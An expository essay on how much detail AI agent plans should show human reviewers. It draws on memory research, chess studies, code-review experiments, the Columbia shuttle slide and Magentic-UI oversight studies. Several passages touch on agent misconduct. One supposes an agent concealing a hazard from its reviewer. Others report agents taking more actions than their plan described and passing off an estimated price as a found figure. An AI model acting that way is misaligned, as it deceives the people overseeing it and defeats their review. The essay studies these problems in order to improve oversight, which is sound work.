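# Choosing the level of abstraction for plans that humans must review

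## Plans, levels of detail and the reviewer's task

An AI agent is a program, today usually running on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, filling in web forms and sending messages. Many agents first write a plan, which is a set of intended steps with their order and purpose, and wait for a person to agree before carrying it out. This person, the reviewer, can approve the plan, refuse it, change it or ask questions about it.

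Correcting a sentence is usually easier than undoing an action, and some actions can't be undone. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that runs nothing until the user accepts a plan. The user types a task, the system replies with a list of steps in ordinary language, and the user edits the list or asks for changes. A run can last from a few minutes to several hours, so clearing up a misunderstanding beforehand avoids a good deal of wasted time. The user may also know something the agent doesn't. If the task is to buy a laptop charger and the plan is to look on Amazon, a user who knows that only the manufacturer's site sells the official one can correct the plan in a few seconds.

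Reviewing a plan involves more than reading it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a person who oversees an agent has to authorize its actions, judge whether its choices are accurate and its steps are safe and appropriate, and foresee their possible consequences. Foreseeing consequences is probably the hardest of these tasks, because it often depends on facts about the reviewer's own organization that the plan doesn't include.

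Human choice among machine-written plans also appears in AI safety theory. Eric Drexler proposed the open agency model as an alternative to the picture of a single powerful agent that forms its plans internally and perhaps in secret. In an open agency, some AI systems write a variety of proposals, others criticize and compare them, and others carry out the selected plan in small increments, within a budget and a schedule. In a later essay, *Role Architectures*, Drexler makes choice "a human function", with AI systems supplying evaluation and explanation. Plans must be explicit, since the systems that execute them must be able to read them. Drexler says only "with caveats" that people can read them too, and he treats a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. A plan precise enough for a machine to execute may still be far too long for a person to study, and the model does not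 specify how much of each plan the person should see.

The plans are also getting longer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems by how long the same tasks take human experts, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. By November, the figure for the best models had reached about a work week, according to a secondhand account in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that, as chains of action grow longer and more complex, people cannot approve each action, and it recommends human decisions at defined points instead. Someone must then decide what to show the reviewer at those points.

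### A database move in 100 actions

Suppose a company wants to move its customer records to a new database, and an agent proposes to do it in 5 stages: survey the old data, copy the records, test the copy, switch traffic to the new database, and retire the old system. Each stage has 5 steps and each step has 4 actions, which makes 100 actions. A plan's level of abstraction is how much each line stands for, so the agent could show this plan at any of three levels: 5 stages, 25 steps or 100 actions.

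| Level | Lines to read | One line stands for | Time at 30 seconds a line | A line from the copying stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | 5 | 20 actions | 2.5 minutes | Copy the records |
| Step | 25 | 4 actions | 12.5 minutes | Select the records to copy |
| Action | 100 | 1 action | 50 minutes | Restrict the export to accounts marked "active" |

The 30 seconds is an assumption to make the arithmetic easy. A reviewer might glance at one command and spend ten minutes on the next.

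The four actions under "Select the records to copy" are a refinement of that line, meaning the more detailed steps that carry out a higher-level step. Most steps have several possible refinements. The agent could export every account, only the active ones, or only those that changed in the last five years, and the line would be a fair description of each. So a reviewer who approves the line has not picked one of them. Research on automated planning formally studies when such an approval nevertheless covers every refinement.

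The harm comes from combining two actions that are each defensible alone. The company has active accounts and archived ones, which belong to former customers and which it must still be able to produce for, say, a tax audit. Action 23, in stage 2, restricts the copy to active accounts. This makes the move quicker, and the archived accounts remain in the snapshots, which are saved states of the old database. Action 95, in stage 5, deletes the old snapshots, which is ordinary housekeeping once the new database holds everything. But when the agent does both and switches the old database off, the archived accounts are lost. The tests in stage 3 might not catch this, because they could compare each copied record with its original and find every one correct.

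A cross-branch hazard is a harm that arises only from the combination of two or more steps in different parts of the plan, each harmless alone. A reviewer can study one stage carefully, correctly find nothing wrong with it, and still miss the hazard.

### Two ways to approve the wrong plan

A detail is consequential if knowing and understanding it would change the reviewer's decision. In the database plan, the consequential detail is the combination of actions 23 and 95. A reviewer can approve the plan without knowing about this combination in two quite different ways.

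Suppose the agent shows the five stages. The reviewer spends two or three minutes on them, finds the order sensible (test before switching, retire last) and approves. This is a hidden-detail error, which means the reviewer wrongly approved a plan because the level they reviewed did not show the consequential detail. Reading more carefully would not have helped much, since "Copy the records" does not mention the filter. A suspicious reviewer could have asked which records, but would have needed some reason to ask. Showing the 25 steps might not help either, if the two relevant lines are "Select the records to copy" and "Clear old storage".

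If the agent instead shows all 100 actions, the reviewer can see both of the actions that together create the hazard, but reaches action 23 after 11 minutes and action 95 after 47, and has to connect them across 36 minutes of other commands. A reviewer who misses the connection and approves the plan makes an overload error, which is a wrong approval that happens because the consequential detail was shown but not noticed or understood among the rest. The definition includes "understood" because a reviewer might notice and remember both actions and still not know that the snapshots are the last place where the archived accounts exist.

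The two errors can end in the same loss, but the natural remedy for a hidden-detail error is to show more, while for an overload error it is to show less or to arrange it better. Overload errors are also easier to blame on the reviewer. A company that investigates one will find the deletion in the text that the reviewer approved, and may well conclude that the reviewer was careless, even though reviewing the display required nearly an hour of unbroken attention.

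Zhu and Cai (2026) describe both failures in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents. They reason that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a low-level command, while an operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. They offer this as an argument, not a measured result, and ask that evaluations of oversight record what people detect, how long they take and how heavy their mental load is.

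It might seem that a good summary escapes the dilemma. The agent could keep to five lines and word one of them "Copy active accounts only; archived accounts stay in the old snapshots". That is still short, and it gives the reviewer a real chance. The trouble is that somebody has to know which detail deserves the space. An agent that had recognized the danger would presumably have repaired the plan, so the details most in need of a reviewer's eye will often be those whose importance the agent missed. (An agent that wanted to conceal the danger would not volunteer the line either.)

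A third problem arises when the agent departs from its plan. Mozannar and colleagues often found their agents performing more actions within a step than its description implied. Users may not be watching for this. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who work with agents. Several treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, and checked it instead of the code because the code took much longer to check. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 worked at one company. Still, the habit is risky wherever it occurs, because even a more detailed plan would not reveal actions the agent took outside it.

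### Abstraction, coverage and the unit of approval

"Show the reviewer more detail" can mean several things, and people run three choices together under that phrase.

Plan displays differ in their level of abstraction, as in the table above. They also differ in coverage, which is how much of the plan they include. An agent might show all 20 actions of stage 2 and nothing of the other four stages. Every line would be fully concrete, but the reviewer would see only the filter, because the deletion is in another stage. A display with one line for each of the five stages would cover the whole plan but specify almost none of it.

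The remaining choice is the unit of approval, meaning what one "yes" authorizes: a standing rule ("you may always read this database"), a whole plan, a stage, or a single action. This can change without changing the plan's text. With the five-line outline, the agent might ask once and then run all 100 actions, or it might ask before each stage. Asking before each stage gives the reviewer a pause before stage 5, even if they have seen no further detail. They could use it to search the new database for an archived account, though they might not think to. A rule that "a human must approve the full plan" doesn't specify the level of abstraction or, arguably, the coverage, so a company could comply by showing the reviewer a five-line outline and an approval button.

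Magentic-UI shows the reviewer a complete plan made of fairly abstract steps, and the reviewer accepts it once to start the run. The system still stops during the run to request approval for individual actions that look risky or hard to reverse.

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) treats the level of task abstraction, the level of transparency and the medium of communication as separate dimensions. Transparency here means whether the agent reveals its current condition, the reasoning behind a decision, or its future intentions. Separating abstraction from transparency is useful for plans because a line at any level of abstraction can include a reason. If the agent gave as its reason for action 23 that archived accounts are safe in the snapshots, the reviewer would be forewarned on reaching action 95, but action 23 would be as abstract as before.

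### Is the level of detail still an open problem?

In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) list twelve open challenges, including how an agent should choose an appropriate level of detail. They count this among the overarching challenges, which affect all communication between people and agents. When discussing how an agent should convey what it is about to do, they write that the right level of detail is unclear for complex plans that use many tools. They tentatively suggest basing it on what the user already expects, so that the agent describes expected steps briefly and draws attention to surprising ones before running them. This is sensible advice, but it requires the agent to predict reasonably well what would surprise this particular user.

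Two of their invented scenarios come close to the two errors. In one, an agent that manages storage deletes files it considers obsolete, including project documents the user had meant to review first. In the other, an agent that runs a user's social media accounts reports every draft and schedule change, and the overwhelmed user misses a notice that a post will now coincide with a sensitive industry event. The storage scenario doesn't quite fit a hidden-detail error, because the agent never consulted the user.

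Bansal and colleagues add that too much detail, besides taking up the reviewer's attention, may prevent the agent from trying an alternative or recovering from a failure. The database plan has this problem. Stage 1 surveys the old data, and the right actions for stage 2 depend on what the survey finds. An agent that commits to all 100 actions in advance is partly guessing, and a reviewer who approved those exact actions would have to renew the approval whenever a guess turned out wrong.

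Later work has not settled the question. Several of the same researchers built Magentic-UI partly to address their own list, and Mozannar and colleagues report that editing a plan may take too much effort as the number of steps grows. They leave hierarchical plans, whose steps contain substeps, to future work. The prototype arranged its record of completed work in collapsible panels by task, step and action, but many participants still found long histories overwhelming. That result concerns reviewing completed work, so it may not fully apply to plans. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) likewise calls for the right level of detail, because too much information overwhelms people. Dhanorkar and colleagues found a related problem among developers, who struggled to judge how specific their own instructions to an agent should be. Zhu and Cai note that existing systems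 suggest involving people at decision points and anomalies but do not establish the correct threshold for doing so.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent list of challenges, has no separate entry for the level of detail. Its five headings are understanding people, managing authority and commitments, conveying disagreements and explanations, strategic influence and deception, and learning in both directions. Much of the problem reappears under authority, so the lack of a separate entry doesn't mean it was solved in the two years between the lists. Mirsky and colleagues warn there that repeated requests for approval burden users, and that handing a decision to a person achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. More detail can supply some of the missing context, but reading it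 takes up the reviewer's time.

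## How much of a plan a reviewer can hold in mind

To catch the hazard in the database plan, a reviewer must still remember action 23 when they reach action 95. This takes working memory, which holds a little information briefly while a person thinks with it. People use it to add 47 and 36 in their heads, or to work out which earlier word a pronoun refers to.

Working memory has a small capacity, often given as seven items, plus or minus two. The experiments behind that number tested something other than reading a page, so they don't support the rule designers sometimes draw from it, that no page or menu should have more than seven entries. For the database plan, that rule would allow the five stages and forbid the 25 steps.

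### Seven digits, four chunks

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, pointed out that a limit of about seven turned up in several quite different tasks. When people had to identify a tone from a known set, they began to confuse the tones once the set had more than about six. When dots flashed on a screen, people could tell their number at a glance only up to six or so. Most people could repeat a string of about seven digits after hearing it. Only the digit task tests memory in the ordinary sense. Miller ended by suspecting that the recurring seven was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence", and did not claim that one mechanism explained all these limits.

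Miller's idea of the chunk has held up better than his number. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one unit because the group is already familiar. Most people can't repeat the twelve binary digits 101000111001 after one hearing. But someone who has learned to hear each group of three as a number from 0 to 7 has to remember only the four numbers 5, 0, 7 and 1.

Chunking also makes seven too high an estimate of basic capacity, since a person who repeats seven digits has probably grouped some of them or rehearsed them silently. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, therefore focused on experiments that make grouping and rehearsal difficult. In some, a list of digits stops without warning and the listener has to give the last few, and in others, an array of letters appears too briefly for anyone to group them. People in these experiments retain three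 to five chunks, about four on average. Cowan regards Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Four is also disputed, and Cowan acknowledges that some researchers doubt that short-term memory is a separate system at all.

A plan can have more than four lines, because a written plan stays on the screen, while the material in all these memory experiments disappears. A reviewer who has forgotten stage 2 can scroll back to it. The limit applies to the facts that the reviewer has to relate to one another at the same moment. A reviewer who only wants to make sure that no action sends data outside the company can judge each of the 100 actions separately and forget it before reading the next. That is long and dull, but it puts little load on working memory. The hazard involves only two of the 100 actions, but it is harder to find because the reviewer has to combine them.

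### What a chess master sees in five seconds

If capacity is about four chunks, how much of a plan a reviewer can hold in mind depends on how much each chunk contains, which differs from reader to reader. The classic evidence is *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), which tested a master, a strong amateur (a "Class A" player) and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. Some positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. Others were real positions with the pieces rearranged at random.

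| Player | Pieces correct, real position | Pieces correct, random position | Pieces in the first chunk | Chunks per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 2 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| Class A | 8 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Beginner | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 5.3 |

All figures are averages for middle-game positions, and those for random positions are readings that Gobet and Simon later took from the published graph.

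The master remembered four times as many pieces as the beginner when the position made sense, but had no advantage when it didn't. A better general memory would have helped in both cases, so Chase and Simon concluded that the master had an ordinary short-term memory and a large stock of familiar patterns. To find the patterns, they timed the pauses between pieces as players put them down. Pieces put down within two seconds of each other usually had some chess relation, such as one defending the other, while pieces separated by a longer pause were related about as often as by chance. Over three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three familiar types, such as a chain of pawns.

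Chase and Simon expected stronger players to recall larger chunks but the same number of them. Contrary to their theory, the master recalled more chunks as well. They suggested that the master might be organizing chunks into some larger structure, or filling in part of the board from general knowledge of how such positions look.

The 1973 experiment also had only one player at each level, and its finding that stronger players had no advantage on random positions did not hold up. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest on random positions in all but the 1973 one. The advantage is small. A player rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale for chess players recalls about one more piece from a random board and about five more from a real one. Gobet and Simon still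 attribute the advantage to chunks, because someone who knows a great many patterns will occasionally find one on a random board by chance. A later meta-analysis, *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found a similarly small advantage outside chess.

This suggests that expertise lets a reviewer hold much more of a plan in mind when the plan follows familiar patterns, but only a little more when it doesn't. The master complained about positions that looked "unreasonable". An AI agent may well reach a sound result through actions that no engineer would have chosen, and an engineer reviewing its plan would then lose much of the advantage of expertise.

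### Which facts have to be read together

In cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s, element interactivity is the number of elements a person must consider at once because each affects the meaning of the others. High interactivity makes even short material hard on working memory. A list of 50 foreign words has low interactivity, since a person can learn each word without the others. A short sentence in the same language can have high interactivity, because the word order, the endings and the verb all depend on one another.

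Someone who is to recognize the hazard in the database plan has to bring together roughly five facts:

- The copy leaves out the archived accounts.
- After the copy, only the old database and its snapshots contain those accounts.
- The plan deletes the snapshots.
- The plan switches the old database off.
- The company must still be able to produce the archived records.

Five facts is slightly above Cowan's average, but the count depends on the reader. A database engineer knows what retiring a system involves, and would probably read the second, third and fourth facts as the single fact that everything on the old side goes away. That leaves three facts to relate. A manager has to treat each fact separately, and must first find out what a snapshot is.

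The engineer's advantage is even greater in routine parts of the plan. Suppose actions 69 to 72, in stage 4, are to stop new entries in the old database, wait for the copy to catch up, give the application the new database's address, and allow entries again. An engineer recognizes a cutover, the usual way of moving a running service from one system to another, and takes in the four lines as one chunk. The manager sees four separate instructions and can't tell whether their order matters.

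The archived accounts, however, may mean more to the manager, who hears "archived" and thinks of former customers, tax audits and a legal duty to keep records. To the engineer, it may be just a value in a status column. Each has a chunk that the other lacks, and recognizing the hazard takes both, so a company that sends the plan only to its most technical employee could still miss it.

### Why explanations can get in an expert's way

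Writing every plan for the less expert reader and letting the expert skim may make the expert's review worse. Research on teaching has found that explanations and worked steps that help beginners can make more knowledgeable learners do worse, which is called the expertise reversal effect. The usual account is that experts spend effort reading the explanation and fitting it to what they already know, without benefiting from it.

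The effect has fairly good support. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarizes a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 176 results from 60 studies. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.505), while those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less. According to The eLearning Coach, which covers the same 2025 analysis of 5,924 participants, novices gained more from getting help than experts gained from going without it. It also reports that the effect varied with the subject and the level of education.

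Most of those studies compared people who already differed in knowledge and may have differed in other ways too. Rey and Fischer (2013), in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, tried to create the expertise experimentally, with 93 students. The effect replicated when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it.

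How far this carries over to plan review is uncertain. A lesson should leave the student knowing more next week, while a reviewer needs to reach one correct decision now. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* also points out that "expert" in this research means a person who knows how to do the particular task, whatever their profession. An engineer with twenty years' experience who is an expert on cutovers may be a complete novice on the company's duties to former customers. The right amount of explanation therefore probably varies from line to line for the same reader, and some planning algorithms do try to adjust detail to what a reader knows.

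If explanations help novice reviewers more than omitting them helps experts, an agent that must guess a reviewer's expertise should err on the side of explaining. An expert loses some time and patience reading an unneeded explanation, but a novice without one may be unable to judge that line of the plan at all.

### Code reviewers and scattered defects

Code review resembles plan review much more than chess or schoolwork does, because a developer tries to find defects in someone else's proposed changes before they take effect. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, review one small change and two large ones to a text editor whose code they did not know. The researchers had planted most of the defects. Some were local, so a reviewer could find them by reading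 one place in the code. Others were delocalized, so a reviewer had to combine information from different places, much as with a cross-branch hazard.

Forty-five of the participants also took a working memory test in which they remembered letters while doing arithmetic. Their scores had almost no correlation with the number of local defects they found (Kendall's tau of −0.01, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). The correlation with the number of delocalized defects they found was modest but statistically significant, at 0.24. The theory predicts a correlation there, because a reviewer can find delocalized defects only by relating separate facts. Even so, many people with high scores found few of them.

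Reviewing time mattered at least as much as working memory. In Baum and colleagues' statistical model, scoring ten points higher on the 50-point memory test was associated with finding about 0.9 more delocalized defects out of six, and so was spending about 40 more minutes on the review. These are correlations, and people who take longer may be more careful in other ways. Still, reviewing time is the only one of the two that a company can increase.

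Reviewers found the same type of delocalized defect, two swapped arguments in a call to another part of the program, much less often in a large change than in a small one. Every reviewer saw both changes. In the small change, which displayed 31 lines of code, they found the defect 76% of the time. The large change, one of several, displayed 490 lines and contained two such defects, and reviewers found each of them between 32% and 40% of the time.

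Working memory may not explain this drop. If it did, the larger change should have hurt people with lower memory scores more, and Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign of that. The reviewers may instead have read faster or tried less hard. They spent 30 minutes on average on the first large change and 21 on the second, which looks like fatigue.

Delocalized defects weren't always harder to find than local ones, either. In the small change, reviewers found the delocalized defect more often than the average local one (76% against 50%). In one of the large changes the two rates were equal, at about 35%, and in the other, reviewers found delocalized defects about half as often as local ones (21% against 41%). These comparisons are rough because the defects also differed in other ways. Perhaps reviewers can combine two facts when both are on the screen but struggle when a lot of other material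 separates them, which would make actions 23 and 95 hard to connect.

Baum and colleagues also tried to help reviewers by putting related pieces of code next to each other. With the better order, in the comparison that kept each file together, the median reviewer found 8.7 defects an hour, against 5.5 with the worse one. The difference was not statistically significant, and another comparison of orders gave no clear direction. Placing action 95 directly below action 23 is a reasonable idea that this experiment neither confirms nor rules out. (Experiments on nested process diagrams bear on a related problem, the effort of combining facts from different branches.)

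Summaries can give a reviewer more to learn by introducing new terms. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a study of machine-learning explanations, Lage and colleagues had people use sets of logical rules to predict a system's answer, check an answer, or judge whether a changed input would make the answer wrong. Newly defined concepts in the rules affected performance more than repeated terms did. The researchers called these new concepts "cognitive chunks", which is a little confusing because a chess master's chunks are patterns the master already knows. If an agent sums up twenty actions as "legacy reconciliation", the manager has nineteen fewer lines to read but must learn a new term.

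### When an expert assumes the usual contents

The engineer who recognizes a cutover in actions 69 to 72 saves effort by not thinking about each line. But suppose the agent has swapped the first two actions, so that it waits for the copy to catch up before it stops new entries. Anything that customers change between those two actions will be missing from the new database. Because all four familiar lines are there, the engineer might see "cutover" and move on without noticing that the order is wrong.

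Some of the evidence suggests a risk that reviewers will substitute their knowledge of what is usual for seeing what is there. When the players in Chase and Simon's experiment ran out of pieces that they clearly remembered, they often worked out where the remaining pieces ought to be, and they made relatively many errors. The master did this more than the others. Chase and Simon also cite an earlier finding that a person could get over 44% of the pieces right by setting up a typical master's position. But these players were working from memory after seeing the board for five seconds, while the engineer can look at the screen for as long as they like.

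Eye-movement studies use material that stays in view. *Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations* (Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö, 2011) combined 296 results on how experts and non-experts look at images and diagrams from the experts' fields. Experts looked more at task-relevant areas and less at redundant ones. This is efficient as long as those areas really are redundant. In the reordered cutover, the order of the first two lines is what an experienced reader would have learned not to check.

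Other results favor experts. In two of their own experiments with random positions, Gobet and Simon counted how often players put a piece where none had been, or put the wrong piece there. With five seconds to look, masters made the fewest such errors in both experiments (2.4 per position against 5.5 and 3.9 for two weaker groups in one, and 1.0 against 3.1 and 3.4 in the other), though the differences were not statistically significant. The code reviewers with more professional experience also tended to find more defects of both kinds. So experience probably helps overall, with the danger limited to small departures from a routine the expert has seen many times.

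None of these studies asked experts to find a changed step in a familiar procedure, so the size of the danger is unknown. A simple experiment would give engineers and novices the same cutover with two actions swapped and count how many in each group notice. In the meantime, an agent could compare its four actions with the standard procedure and state any difference on the line itself, as in "Cutover, but entries continue until the copy has caught up". The agent would only have to detect the difference, and the engineer could judge whether it is dangerous.

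## What a high-level plan leaves out

An agent can point out a departure from the usual procedure only if it has noticed one. Most lines of a high-level plan mention no departure, so the reviewer has to judge all 20 actions of stage 2 from the words "Copy the records", which give little more than the actions' purpose.

A summary keeps the purpose of the actions because they have it in common. The agent puts 20 actions under one line because they all serve the copying, and a short line that is true of all 20 can't say much else. The filter in action 23 doesn't describe the other 19 actions, so the summary leaves it out. Summarizing therefore tends to remove unusual details, and a detail that would change the reviewer's decision is often unusual.

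Even a plan written one level above the actions leaves out a lot. If each of the 25 steps had three possible refinements, those steps would fit 3²⁵, or about 847 billion, different complete plans. Most of the differences between those plans wouldn't matter, but the reviewer can't tell from the steps which ones do.

### What drops out of the database plan

A high-level plan leaves out side effects first, because it describes each stage by its purpose. For example, "copy the records" is an accurate description of a stage even if copying millions of records slows the old database while customers are still using it, or the export leaves a file of customer data on a shared disk.

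A high-level plan leaves out exceptions because it describes the typical case. Suppose one action tells the copying program to skip any record that causes an error, and 200 accounts are skipped because the new database can't store some character in the customer's name. A plan that says the agent will copy the records is still accurate in the ordinary sense, but a reviewer will probably take it to mean all of them.

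A high-level plan usually includes irreversible actions but doesn't show that they are irreversible. For example, "Retire the old system" covers both switching off the old database, which an engineer could reverse in minutes, and deleting the snapshots, which nobody can reverse. The agent groups the two because they have the same purpose, so the reviewer sees a single step that looks routine.

Assumptions and failed searches are harder to recover, because they aren't actions. The agent leaves out the archived accounts because it assumes the snapshots will keep them. While preparing the plan, it may also have searched the company's documents for a rule on how long to keep former customers' records, found nothing, and carried on. A list of all 100 actions could omit both the assumption and the failed search. The reviewer would learn of them only if the agent gave its reasons or noted what it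 had failed to find.

A high-level plan also leaves out how its items are connected. In *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint*, an essay against slide presentations, Tufte takes an example from an article on business planning by Gordon Shaw, Robert Brown and Philip Bromiley. A company's five-year plan lists three goals: raise market share by 25%, raise profits by 30%, and introduce ten new products a year. Better marketing might raise market share and so profits, which would then pay for new products. New products might instead bring in customers and profits, or a windfall might pay for advertising and new products that win market share. The plan fits all three strategies because a list can show order, priority or group membership, but not how one item causes another.

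The database plan shows the order of its five stages, but it doesn't show the hazard, which is that stage 5 is safe only if stage 2 has copied everything worth keeping.

### The last line of the Columbia slide

The space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven were lost on the return to Earth in February 2003. Debris had struck the shuttle's left wing 81 seconds after liftoff, and engineers on the Debris Assessment Team tried to estimate the damage while it was in orbit. A slide from their briefing has become the standard example of a summary that obscures the most important fact. The slide reported an analysis rather than a plan, but managers had to use it to decide whether to investigate further.

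The slide concerned Crater, a computer model for estimating how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's protective tiles. Its title was "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". In tests, Crater had predicted more penetration than actually occurred, so a reader of the title could easily conclude that any error would be on the safe side. The last line of the slide gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 cubic inches for the test. The debris was therefore about 640 times larger than anything in the data behind the reassuring title. (Later analysis put the figure at 400.)

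The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprints Edward Tufte's analysis of this slide. Tufte, a Yale specialist in the display of information, counted six levels of hierarchy for 11 short sentences. The decisive comparison was near the bottom of both the page and the hierarchy. "Significant" or "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill everyone on board. Tufte suggested changing the title to state that the test data showed the models to be irrelevant. The board agreed that a senior manager could read the slide without realizing that lives were at stake.

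The engineers' briefing, which took 40 minutes even after cuts, was then shortened again to a three-minute topic at the meeting of the Mission Management Team, the senior group in charge of the flight. In a passage Tufte quotes, the board found that the uncertainties and assumptions were lost when a manager condensed the briefing into an informal spoken report. The people at the 40-minute briefing could have read the last line, so their mistake resembles an overload error, while the Mission Management Team's was closer to a hidden-detail error.

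Don Norman, who wrote *The Design of Everyday Things*, rejected Tufte's reading in *In Defense of PowerPoint*. He agreed that the slide was bad, but thought it needed less text. He argued that the engineers had considered the difference in size and judged it unimportant, so they put it in small type, as anyone presenting a conclusion should. In his view, their mistake was in the analysis, and it is obvious only in hindsight.

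Norman has a point, since Tufte's better title would have required an author who already saw that the tests were irrelevant. An agent that summarizes its own plan faces the same difficulty. But this is also why a reviewer may need facts that the author considers minor, since part of the reviewer's job is to catch the author's mistakes.

Norman's account of what the engineers believed is less convincing, because they don't seem to have settled the question. According to the board, the engineers reported the Crater analysis as incomplete and uncertain, but the manager who received it took it to be rigorous. The engineers had also asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused.

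Another critic, the political scientist Bob Horn, called hierarchy one of the major ways of managing complexity, though he agreed that this slide used it confusingly (interview excerpted in Atkinson's *Five Experts Dispute Edward Tufte on PowerPoint*). He seems right, since a plan of 100 actions would be hard to discuss without some levels.

In his later defence, *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports*, Tufte cites two review boards, in 2003 and 2005, that examined hundreds of NASA slide presentations and preferred written technical reports. Their opinion carries weight, but neither board tested whether managers given a report would have decided differently.

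The slide was not the only problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Boeing engineers who ran Crater were running it for the first time without guidance from more experienced colleagues. NASA (2011) adds that the Debris Assessment Team lacked the official standing that would have placed it under the shuttle program's procedures. Its only guidance was that managers expected results by January 24. Columbia therefore shows how people can bury a decisive fact when they condense information, but not how much difference a better summary would have made.

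### Three ways to condense an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people find errors in Magentic-UI's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could watch the agent work, edit its plan, and read its log, which described each action and summarized groups of actions. Ordering a pizza went wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, and collecting tuna appetizer recipes went wrong in 5 of 10. The third task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

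Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate, which looked like any other number. This happened six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affects the aquarium's price, and only two participants noticed. It consistently made the opposite assumption for the Seattle Children's Museum. The aquarium's website requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency, while the museum's website lists all its prices on one page. The agent may have taken the easier path each time, and if so, it had no decision about residency to report.

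For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter displays by hand and asked participants to judge answers from completed runs. The flowchart showed the main actions in order. The citation display was a short text justifying the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification was a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could also open the full log.

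| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The counts follow from the percentages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, and the times include thinking aloud and typing an answer.

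The ranking is suggestive at best. Each display had its own tasks, so the flowchart may have done badly because its tasks were harder. The scoring also differed slightly, with "Insufficient information" counting as a correct response to both wrong answers in the citation display but to only one of the two in each of the others. Participants using the specification took the most time and went back to the full log most often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display), so some of the specification's advantage may come from the extra checking.

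Participants did value what the specification added. Several praised the list of assumptions, and one ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other displays made the agent seem more confident than was justified.

### Why a reasonable process reassured people

When participants explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought they would have followed a similar process.

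This is a sensible way to test the method, and it sometimes worked. In one flowchart task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that people with children had recommended. A participant saw that no step checked whether a reviewer had children, and correctly rejected the answer. Readers can spot a missing step in an outline, but they usually can't tell when the agent carried out a step badly, because the outline gives only the step's purpose.

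The more often flawed plans look reasonable in outline, the less a reasonable outline should reassure a reviewer. Suppose one plan in five has a serious flaw, and 90% of sound plans and 80% of flawed ones look reasonable in outline. Out of 100 plans, 72 sound ones and 16 flawed ones look reasonable, so a reviewer who sees a reasonable outline should lower their estimate of the chance of a flaw from 20% to 16 in 88, or about 18%. These numbers are invented, but language models are good at writing sensible outlines, so the true percentages for sound and flawed plans may well be close. For example, the five stages of the database plan look reasonable whether or not the agent copies the archived accounts.

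### More confidence, the same wrong approvals

For the third study, the researchers combined the full log with a checklist and a list of assumptions. Participants could click a requirement to see the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether the agent had, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with one close to the ordinary Magentic-UI display. Half of the answers were wrong.

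| Result | Ordinary display | Combined display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers approved | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average confidence in those wrong approvals (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |

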